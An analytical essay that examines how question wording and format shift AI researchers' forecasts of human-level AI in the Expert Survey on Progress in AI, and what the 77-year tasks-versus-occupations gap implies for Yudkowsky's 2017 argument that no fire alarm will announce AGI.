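# Framing effects in AI expert surveys and Yudkowsky's "no fire alarm" argument

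## What Yudkowsky argued in 2017 and where the survey came in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of mental work. Definitions vary, and opinions about when such systems will arrive vary much more. A common way to estimate the date is to survey AI researchers, but their answers can change a lot when the same question is worded differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

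In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky used one such effect as evidence for a much broader claim, that no clear and agreed sign will announce the approach of AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay by quoting its closing lines, in which Yudkowsky tells readers that they will go on feeling uncertain and "can either act despite that, or not act." The essay begins with smoke and discusses the survey in only a few sentences near the middle, so how much the survey adds to the argument depends on the passages around it.

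### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky thinks that giving people evidence of a fire is not a fire alarm's main function, though most people would say it is. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was actually a fire, and he considers smoke coming from under a door stronger evidence than a ringing alarm. Yet people often stay seated when they see smoke but leave when an alarm rings.

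The sitting still comes from an experiment in Latané and Darley's (1968) *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. The two psychologists gave students a questionnaire to fill out in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even once the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors feigning indifference, 10% reported it. According to a textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people on their own noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, while in the groups nobody noticed it for more than 20 seconds.

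If each student in a group of three had acted like a student alone, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38%.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure but tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, so everyone mistakes the others' calm for real confidence. An alarm ends this by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Yudkowsky's sense, a fire alarm is a sign that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now socially acceptable, so nobody loses face by leaving.

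Yudkowsky also argues that people who stay seated in a smoke-filled room are afraid of looking foolish, though they think doubt about the fire is holding them back. If doubt were the cause, he reasons, they should hesitate even more when they hear a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is.

This last step is open to question. Grace (2021), who doubts that fire alarms work this way at all, notes that Latané and Darley leaned toward a slightly different reading, in which people surrounded by relaxed companions fail to see the smoke as dangerous. On that reading, the companions change what a person believes, and embarrassment matters less. Another explanation is diffusion of responsibility, where each bystander leaves it to someone else to act. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* lists it among Latané and Darley's own explanations, and Yudkowsky gives it as a main cause in a separate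 post, *Bystander Apathy*, but he doesn't use it in the fire alarm essay.

Yudkowsky expected the basic effect to survive psychology's replication crisis, though he put a "maybe-not marker" on it. It has mostly survived. CNM cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 105 studies and 7,500 participants, which found that people help more when fewer others are present. The difference shrank when the need for help was unambiguous. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes an apparent counterexample. Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard's team studied security footage of 219 street disputes in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town, and found that bystanders stepped in almost every time, and more often when there were more of them. The lack of ambiguity may explain this result too, since a street fight is hard to mistake for something else. Yudkowsky's argument relies only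 on ambiguous cases, such as smoke from a vent that could be steam.

### The policy of waiting, and five grounds against it

In the essay, Yudkowsky responds to people who thought AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work yet on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He points out that this view implies a plan, whether or not anyone states it, to wait until some future event shows that AGI is near and start work then. He gives five reasons for thinking the plan is bad.

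One is that distance in time is a poor excuse for doing nothing. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone who proposes waiting should have a schedule showing what work should begin when. Yudkowsky says that waiting without one is just procrastination. This argument would hold even if forecasting were easy and everyone knew the arrival date.

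Yudkowsky also argues from history that major inventions very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people who are about to build them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky takes these examples to show that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

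Sources differ on the details of the Wright story. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* gives the fifty-year version as Wright's own confession in 1908, seven years after the event, while Time has him saying "a thousand years" shortly after a glider test. He was badly wrong in both versions. More importantly, two striking cases can't establish "very often". That would require knowing how many inventors judged the distance about right, and the essay gives no count. The cases do show that experts at the very front of a field can misjudge how far away an advance is, which is a weaker claim but still a problem for anyone who plans to wait for the experts.

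Yudkowsky's argument about peak knowledge builds on this. He argues that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed people can achieve it, so what the average researcher knows has little bearing on the date. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi was no longer a skeptic, because by then he could see how to build it. A physicist outside the project probably still thought nuclear power was fifty years off while the reactor was running at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky concludes that people outside the leading project can rarely predict timing with confidence beyond a year or two.

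Yudkowsky also suspects that when researchers call AGI distant because today's work is so laborious, they are estimating how long it would take with today's tools. He asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single computer science graduate to be able to reproduce, in a week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. He compares the researchers to Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists had to split atoms by laborious bombardment. Frontier work will always feel hard to the people doing it, because they aren't paid to do the easy parts, so a change in that feeling can't serve as the alarm.

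### "No models", the panel and the survey

The last ground, which is the one that matters for the survey, is that most talk about AGI being far away does not come from models of future progress in machine learning. Yudkowsky says in passing that the same is true of talk that AGI is near. "I think we're looking at no models," he writes, rather than wrong ones.

His main evidence is an anecdote from a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off (two of them stayed quiet). In the question period, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident could not be done in the next two years. Nobody answered at first. Eventually two panelists did, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a test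 in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring around 50 to 60%, and the panelist felt confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years. An unexpected breakthrough on the schemas a few months later still fell below 80%, and Yudkowsky grants that it did not refute the prediction.

Yudkowsky does not name the conference, but he mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room. It was probably the January 2017 meeting at Asilomar, since the program in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Hassabis on a panel about human-level AI and Yudkowsky among the attendees.

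The question was clever because it asked for the *least* impressive thing that AI would be unable to do within two years. Anyone sure that AGI won't arrive within ten years can easily say that it won't arrive within two, but saying where the boundary lies requires some picture of how the field advances. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panelists were consulting such a picture for the first time. That may be so, but they may also have had a rough picture and not wanted to be publicly wrong about it. The only account of the silence here is from Yudkowsky, who asked the question. He does credit the panelists with realizing, once they thought about it, how hard the two-year forecast was.

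Yudkowsky discusses the survey only after the panel. Katja Grace and colleagues had asked 352 researchers who presented at two large machine learning conferences in 2015 to forecast the automation of human work. Yudkowsky reports that when researchers were asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, their combined forecast reached 50% only after 121 years. Some researchers, chosen at random, were instead asked when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply, and he reports that their combined forecast reached 50% after 44 years. Doing every occupation would seem to require no more than doing every task, yet its forecast was 77 years later.

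Yudkowsky's one-sentence explanation is that the survey asked people for "an estimate they can't estimate", and that there was a social sense of which answer was desirable. Being unable to estimate would explain why the answers could shift at all, and social desirability is meant to explain what shifted them. This continues the charge he had just made, that the panel's members had been saying what would dampen hype and win applause. But he does not say which date each wording made seem respectable, or why the word "occupations" should affect answers so much more than "tasks". Nor does he consider other explanations, such as the different questions the two groups had answered just before.

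### From arguable smoke to no alarm

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be signs of approaching AGI, but he claims that people will always be able to argue about them. Some people had expected that a computer able to beat the world chess champion would mark progress toward AGI. When IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, he says, the main lesson was that chess is surprisingly easy to play with narrow methods. He thinks this will happen repeatedly, because the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overrated. He took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as real news about AI because its techniques were fairly general. Still, anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy too. We might know that a victory at Go comes ten years before AGI if we had watched a thousand Earths go through the same events, but we have seen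 only part of the history of one.

He also doubts that experts will provide the alarm. Judging by their articles, he says, leading researchers will believe AGI is close when they personally see how to build it with current tools, when their jobs stop feeling difficult, or when an AI impresses them in ways that still seem magical, such as in conversation. He expects their jobs to keep feeling difficult, and he considers an AI that impressive in conversation to be more or less an AGI already.

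Yudkowsky therefore forecasts that there will be "no unarguable socially accepted sign of AGI" ten years, five years or two years before it arrives. This allows for growing funding and enthusiasm, and for a flood of startling papers that might push even self-described skeptics to say AGI is ten or fifteen years away. It also allows for a general panic, though he expects that it would have terrible reasons behind it and match the real timeline only by luck. He rules out any sign, short of a running AGI, that everyone recognizes and knows everyone else recognizes.

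Yudkowsky did not number the steps of his argument, and he did not start from the survey. But the line of reasoning that passes through it can be reconstructed like this:

1. Two groups of researchers answered nearly the same question with dates 77 years apart. This is the survey result, and nothing else in the essay supports it.
2. Confident statements that AGI is far away therefore don't come from a working model of AI progress. The survey supports this, and so does the panel's silence, to which Yudkowsky gives much more space.
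3. Without such a model, people will not agree on what a new advance implies about the distance to AGI. The survey bears on this only by way of the missing model. The direct support comes from Wright and Fermi, the gap between peak and average knowledge, the improvement of tools, and the competing readings of Deep Blue and AlphaGo.
4. Without an agreed reading, no sign can make it common knowledge that acting is acceptable, so there will be no fire alarm. This depends on the account of alarms that Yudkowsky drew from the smoke experiment.

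Without the survey, the argument loses its only statistics about AI researchers. The panel still supports the claim that they lack a model, and the historical cases don't depend on the survey. Russell's alien example doesn't need any of the four steps, since a thirty-year warning is a reason to start early even if a good alarm will ring later.

The survey is in some tension with Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge. Conference presenters are a broad sample of the field. Even if they have no model of progress, the few people at the leading project might have one, and by Yudkowsky's own account their knowledge determines when AGI arrives. This may not matter much for his forecast about alarms, because a fire alarm has to convince everyone, and a few insiders who can see AGI coming would not be enough to do that.

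## How the survey questions were worded and how far the answers moved

Yudkowsky cited the first wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of advanced AI, has since repeated the survey with nearly identical questions, so the later waves can show whether the odd 2016 result was a fluke.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first wave. In May and June 2016 the team contacted 1,634 authors from the NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation email didn't mention the survey's content, which reduced the risk that people with strong views about AI's future would reply more often than others. The team also looked up 399 researchers who hadn't replied and found that they differed little from the respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country of origin.

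### Every task, every occupation

Grace's team asked most respondents about tasks, telling them that "high-level machine intelligence" arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."

A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". By the team's definition, that point comes once people could build machines that do any job better than human workers and at lower cost. In the 2022 and 2023 waves, the team also told respondents in both questions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

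The occupations definition refers to an occupation as "the task". If an occupation is a large task, or a bundle of smaller ones, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. They might be able to do every occupation sooner, if some tasks aren't part of any occupation, but not later. So the probability for occupations should be at least as high as the probability for tasks in any year, and should reach 50% no later. Different people answered the two questions, but the team assigned the questions at random, so the group averages should follow the same rule, apart from chance.

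Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached a 50% probability after 45 years when the question asked about tasks and after 122 years when it asked about occupations. It reached 10% after 9 years for tasks and 20 years for occupations.

Yudkowsky's report of this result needs two small corrections. He gives 44 and 121 years, probably because he counted from 2017, when he was writing, while the paper counts from 2016. The gap is 77 years either way. He also reverses the groups, describing occupations as the standard question and tasks as the variant given to a random subset. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 wave, includes a table showing that 259 people answered the tasks question in 2016 and 97 answered the occupations question, which produced the later date.

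The two groups also received different instructions and preliminary questions. Grace and colleagues note that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first estimated when machines could do four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). In 2023 they also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Either difference may have contributed to the gap.

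### Naming the year or naming the probability

A second framing effect, present in all the timing questions, comes from whether the question fixes the probabilities or the years. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of a milestone arriving to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the probability that it will arrive within each of three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The tasks question uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the first wave, which the team kept for consistency. The 2016 paper lists the spans as 10, 25 and 50 years. Each respondent gets one randomly chosen format for the whole survey.

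Answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should write "20" next to 50% in one format and "50%" next to 20 years in the other. But Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that the format affected the answers to all their prediction questions, and the fixed-years format has produced later forecasts in every wave. Earlier forecasting research also found differences between the formats but didn't settle which is more accurate, so the team averages over both.

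The raw answers show the effect before any processing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from the 2023 wave for both questions in both formats:

| | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years, 90% at 50 years | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20 years, 50% at 40 years |
| Occupations | 10% at 40 years, 50% at 70 years, 90% at 100 years | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20 years, 10% at 50 years |

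When the question was about tasks, respondents who named years gave a median 50% chance that machines would outperform people at everything within 20 years, by 2043. Respondents who named probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. When the question was about occupations, the median probability at 20 years was 2%, and respondents who named years didn't reach even 10% until 40 years.

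The table also shows that the question format can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the gap appears in both columns. Among people who named years, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away when the question asked about tasks and 70 years away when it asked about occupations.

Respondents who saw the same wording disagreed widely, which these medians don't show. When asked for the chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, respondents at the 15th percentile said 10% and those at the 85th said 95%.

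The format also matters for more ordinary questions. For the job of retail salesperson, Adamczewski found that the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

### From three answers to one curve

The headline dates come from processing the survey answers in two steps. No respondent drew a curve, and those in the fixed-years format gave a 50% date only if one of their three answers was 50%.

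First, the team fits a curve to each person's three answers. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at time zero and usually has a long tail to the right. Its density is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. If F(t) is the probability that the curve assigns to arrival within t years, and the respondent's answers are probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer picks the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

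(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Suppose one person gave the median answers to the tasks question in the fixed-probabilities format: 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits these answers well, matching the first two and reaching 90% at 53 years.

Suppose someone gave the median answers to the occupations question in the fixed-years format, which were 0%, 2% and 10% at 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 158 years. The person gave no answer for any time beyond 50 years, so the 158 comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

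In the second step, the team averages the individual curves' probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. If one researcher gives the milestone a 90% chance of arriving by 2060 and another gives it 10%, the aggregate forecast for 2060 is 50%, though neither of them thinks the odds are even.

Averaging the raw answers would not give a useful estimate, because some respondents answered "never" or "infinity", which the team entered as 100 million years. For a 50% chance of full automation, the mean is about 784,000 years, though the median is 70.

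In 2023 this procedure put the 50% date for tasks 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away, twice as far, in the fixed-years format. The combined forecast was 24 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the combined forecast, to 93 years.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolated at that rate. The median projection of 19 years is for single areas of AI and doesn't account for any acceleration, but it is much closer to the tasks forecast than to the occupations forecast.

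### The gap in later waves

AI Impacts ran the second wave in the summer of 2022 and received 738 responses, 17% of the researchers contacted, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The third wave, in October 2023, drew on six publication venues where the earlier ones had used two, and 2,778 researchers responded (15%). The preprint's appendix gives the aggregate forecasts for all three waves:

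| Wave | Answers (tasks / occupations) | Tasks: 10% chance | Tasks: 50% chance | Occupations: 10% chance | Occupations: 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The journal version gives 2136 as the occupations date from the 2016 survey, two years earlier than the preprint, which makes no difference here. The gap persisted when the number of people answering each question increased sevenfold, and it never fell below 65 years. It was much smaller at the 10% level, between 10 and 21 years, so the two wordings differ most on dates that are far away under either one.

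The two dates also changed differently between surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the tasks date moved one year earlier while the occupations date moved 26 years later. Then, in little more than a year, the tasks date moved 13 years earlier and the occupations date 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found both of these shifts statistically significant among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format (p = .0001 for tasks and p = .0052 for occupations). The wider pool of conferences probably doesn't explain the shifts, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. Even the format that produced the later tasks date in 2023 gave a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37.

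*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports another large survey of researchers from the same two conferences, run in late 2019, between the first two waves. Its date doesn't belong in the table because the definition had changed. Machines now had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and they no longer had to be cheaper. That is an easier standard than every task, so other things being equal the 50% date should have been earlier than the 2016 survey's 2061, but it was 2060. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress since 2016, or they may have hardly noticed how demanding the definition was, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. AI Impacts says much of the data isn't directly comparable because of the rewording.

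Zhang and colleagues also combined the curves differently, taking the median k and the median θ across respondents. Their method gives 2058 when applied to the 2016 answers. They did ask 2016 participants the old tasks question, and could match the answers of 49 of them. This group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant in so small a sample. The fixed-probabilities format again produced shorter timelines, this time by 57%.

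Grace ran a fourth ESPAI wave in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she wrote that the results were "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still compares the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for the tasks question. No 2024 results have turned up since, so the 69-year gap from 2023 is the latest measurement.

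### One date from two questions

Since the headline dates depend on how the answers are processed, a different analysis might have produced a smaller gap or different dates. Adamczewski tested this on the 2023 data by changing one analysis choice at a time.

The choice of a gamma curve mattered least, although the curve often fits badly. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match a respondent's three answers exactly. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. Yet when he replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the aggregate hardly changed.

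The method of averaging matters much more. The mean gives weight to extreme views, so a minority who expect the milestone in the very distant future can keep the aggregate probability below 80% for centuries. Adamczewski instead used the median probability for each year. He chose it because it gives the same result whether one takes the median across probabilities or across years, but he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

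He also pooled the tasks and occupations answers, giving the two questions equal weight. His estimate appears below with his figures for the original method, which differ slightly from the published ones for occupations:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

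The pooled 80% date is earlier than either original date. Pooling alone would have put it between 2110 and 2843, so the switch to the median must have made it earlier. Adamczewski would rather people quote the 20% and 80% dates than the middle one, and also show the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

On the occupations question, answers for around 2080 and 2100 cluster in two groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average, which passes through 50% in the early 2100s, therefore poorly describes what most respondents think. Answers to the tasks question also vary widely, but they don't split into two groups.

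Pooling gives readers one date, but it can't make the two sets of answers consistent. If machines that can do every task can do every occupation, then 2047 and 2116 can't both be good estimates, and 2073 is a compromise between them. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. He defends it on practical grounds, arguing that people will remember a single number anyway and, given two, can pick the one they like.

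To see which date papers report, he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven of them reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both. Seven papers is a small sample, but AI Impacts had also given only the tasks date when it first summarized its 2022 results. That date was 2059, later corrected to 2060. The summary had no aggregate date for occupations because the team had not yet analyzed those answers, though the team warned in it that the tasks figure was probably lower than the whole survey would show.

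## What the wording gap shows about researchers' beliefs

Four months before Yudkowsky's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander drew a milder conclusion from the same numbers. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2017), he wrote that the gap between the two dates makes it hard to claim that AI experts "actually have a strong opinion" about when human-level AI will arrive. He still found the survey informative because it contradicted a claim he had often heard, that no serious researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. A few dozen respondents considered it certain by then.

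Alexander's reading is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's "no models", because a researcher without a strong opinion may still have a rough model of how AI progresses. *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the gap to show that researchers' opinions are a poor guide to the future. It also objects that the survey paper's abstract lists both dates in a way that lets a quick reader miss the conflict. Opinions can be a poor guide even when they come from a model, so the post doesn't settle Yudkowsky's claim either. How to interpret the gap depends largely on why the occupations question produced later dates.

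### Why occupations came later

Grace and colleagues wrote after the 2023 wave that they did not know what caused the gap.

Yudkowsky's explanation was social pressure, which might favor a late date for occupations. Grace and colleagues described the occupations question as the one that emphasized consequences for employment, and predicting the end of all jobs may sound more alarmist than predicting very capable machines. Someone who wants to sound sober would then give a later date. But respondents were willing to predict that particular jobs would be automated soon. In 2016 they expected truck driving to be automated in 10 to 13 years and retail sales in 10 to 20, depending on the region where they had studied. The survey was also confidential, which should have weakened the pressure, though people may want to seem sober even to themselves. And if social pressure did produce the gap, researchers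 could have had a model and kept quiet about it, so the explanation fits Yudkowsky's essay but doesn't by itself support "no models".

Question order is a more promising explanation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* suggested that people who had just estimated when a series of jobs would be automated wanted to be consistent, so they made each answer later than the one before. A reply confirmed that the job questions came first, ending with a job the respondent expected to be automated especially late. Consistency does require some of this effect, because someone who has just said that the last job is 90 years from automation can't sensibly say that all jobs will be automatable in 45.

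Question order therefore explains the direction of the gap well. It also suggests that the occupations answers were more careful, because the people who gave them had first thought about a hard case. People asked about "every task" may have pictured only ordinary tasks.

But much of the gap already existed before respondents named a last job. In 2016 the forecast for the job of AI researcher alone was 80 years among respondents educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. The group asked about tasks expected machines to do all of them, including those that make up AI research, within 45 years. Alexander guessed that researchers put their own job so late because they know its difficulties in detail, while they picture writing a bestseller (26 years) only vaguely. If he is right, the date depends on how vividly someone imagines the work, which shouldn't affect a forecast based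 on a model of progress. The LessWrong commenter conceded that the answers were still strong evidence that respondents hadn't spent five minutes on the question before the survey, though less extreme evidence than Yudkowsky had suggested.

Only the tasks question told respondents to assume undisrupted science, but this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Both groups could have used the same model, with the occupations group also allowing for a catastrophe that halts research, but they would have had to think such a catastrophe likely. In the 2023 data, the tasks forecast reaches 50% in 2047, while the occupations forecast has reached only 20% by 2051. If D is the chance of a disruption, the occupations forecast should be at least (1 − D) × 50%, even if a disruption rules out automation entirely. A forecast of 20% therefore requires D to be at least 60%. Nothing in the survey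 suggests that researchers think science will probably break down by mid-century. The questions about single jobs also lacked the instruction, yet respondents in the fixed-years format gave a median 90% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073.

Testing the questions led Grace and colleagues to suspect two misreadings. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may date the actual adoption of machines when the question asks only whether it would be feasible. In either case, the group asked about occupations and the group asked about tasks would be forecasting different events, and the gap would not be evidence against their models. The physical reading fits the other answers poorly. In 2023 respondents put wiring a new house 17 years away and every task 24 years away. When they named a job likely to be among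 the last automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), and no manual trade made the top five. The adoption reading is harder to rule out, but it requires many people to have ignored an explicit instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

### An experiment to separate the explanations

These explanations can all be partly true, and the published ESPAI waves can't separate them, because the occupations wording always came with the job questions and without the instruction about science. A survey team could vary each feature on its own:

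| Change to the survey | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Ask about all occupations with no job questions first | Order: the occupations date moves much earlier |
| Have the tasks group date the same jobs first | Order: the tasks date moves later |
| Give both groups the instruction about undisrupted science | Disruption: the gap shrinks |
| State that physical work counts in both questions, and check that respondents aren't dating adoption | Misreading: the gap shrinks |
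| Describe the same work without mentioning jobs or employment | Social pressure: the occupations date moves earlier |

Varying the wording, the job questions and the instruction independently, with two options for each, gives eight versions. The 2023 wave collected 2,488 answers to the two questions, enough for about 311 per version, which is three times the number of people behind the 2016 occupations date. The test in the last row is the hardest to interpret, because a change of wording can alter what people imagine as well as what they feel comfortable saying.

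The team should also show some respondents both questions side by side. No respondent answered both, so the gap can't show that anyone contradicted themselves, although Alexander wrote that the experts' answers contradict each other "and quite often themselves". In 2023, 196 people, or 7% of respondents, did contradict themselves in a different way. They gave a lower probability that something would have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. The team treated these answers as errors and removed them.

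In Adamczewski's figures for the fixed-years format, the mean chance of automation within 20 years was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. Because researchers were randomly assigned to a question set, we can infer that switching sets would have moved their answers by about 22 percentage points on average. Everyone might move by 22 points, or a quarter of researchers might move by 90 points and the rest hardly at all. Some of those who would move might also notice the connection if they saw both questions together and settle on one answer, in which case they would have a usable model that they didn't use when they saw only one question.

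### Disagreement, uncertainty and unstable answers

"No consensus" among experts on AGI can mean that they disagree with each other, that each of them is unsure, or that their answers change with the wording of the question. Only the last is much evidence that they lack a model.

In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected this in 74. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict the answers. By 2023 the regional difference had apparently narrowed, with respondents educated in Asia expecting the milestone 11 years before everyone else combined. Two groups can disagree by decades because they have different models. The wording also changed the answers more than region did. In 2016 the occupations date was 74 years later than the tasks date among respondents from Asia and about 95 years later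 among those from North America, though few people in each region answered the occupations question.

Even someone with a perfect model of a process can be very uncertain about when an event will happen. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The roller knows everything relevant about the die and should still expect 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. The chance of having rolled a 1 is about 10% after 2 rolls, 50% after 14 and 90% after 45. That spread is about as wide as the median tasks forecast of 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50.

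Adamczewski notes in a footnote that, given how much the wording matters, purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" and avoid saying that experts disagree. An unstable opinion exists before the survey but shifts with the wording of the question, while an undefined one doesn't exist until the respondent has to make up an answer. Yudkowsky meant something close to the latter. The wording gap fits either description. Adamczewski treats the point as philosophical and combines the answers anyway.

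Changes over time give some reason to prefer "unstable". Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the expected wait fell by about 35% for both tasks (from 37 years to 24) and occupations (from 142 years to 93). People inventing numbers would be unlikely to produce that match, so respondents may share a sense of how fast AI is progressing without a settled idea of how much progress remains. The earlier waves weaken this evidence somewhat, because between 2016 and 2022 the wait for tasks got shorter while the wait for occupations got longer.

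Forecasts for concrete achievements were steadier. For the 32 narrow tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year. Most of those dates were less than ten years away, so they had less room to move, and the answers still depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. Even so, Yudkowsky's charge is much more convincing for forecasts of when machines will be able to do everything than for forecasts of their next achievements.

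### Extinction estimates and the value of averages

Other questions in the survey give mixed evidence on how fragile researchers' opinions are. A question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research came in two versions in 2023, one with an extra example about bias, and the answers did not differ detectably. Grace and colleagues also asked about human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in three ways:

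| Wording in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers look stable compared with a 69-year gap, and the first two medians were the same in 2022. But the second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of an AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The difference is small in percentage points and, as with tasks and occupations, different people answered each version, but in both cases the gap is in an illogical direction.

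All three versions also asked for a probability in the same way. Karger and colleagues (2023) varied the way they asked in a study of college graduates. When the graduates gave percentages, their median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

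Grace and colleagues cite this study as a warning about their own results. They suggest that expertise and quantitative training might protect AI researchers from such a large effect. They also suggest that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which makes it less likely that estimates would fall sharply if respondents saw new examples. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a substitute for testing the odds version on AI researchers.

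The survey team counts framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of its forecasts but still defends the forecasts as informative. In 2016 it argued that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular, so experts might be able to extrapolate from it. It also cited research showing that the combined predictions of many people are more accurate than those of one person picked at random. AI Impacts adds that its methods compare well with those of other surveys, including a larger one with a response rate of only 4%.

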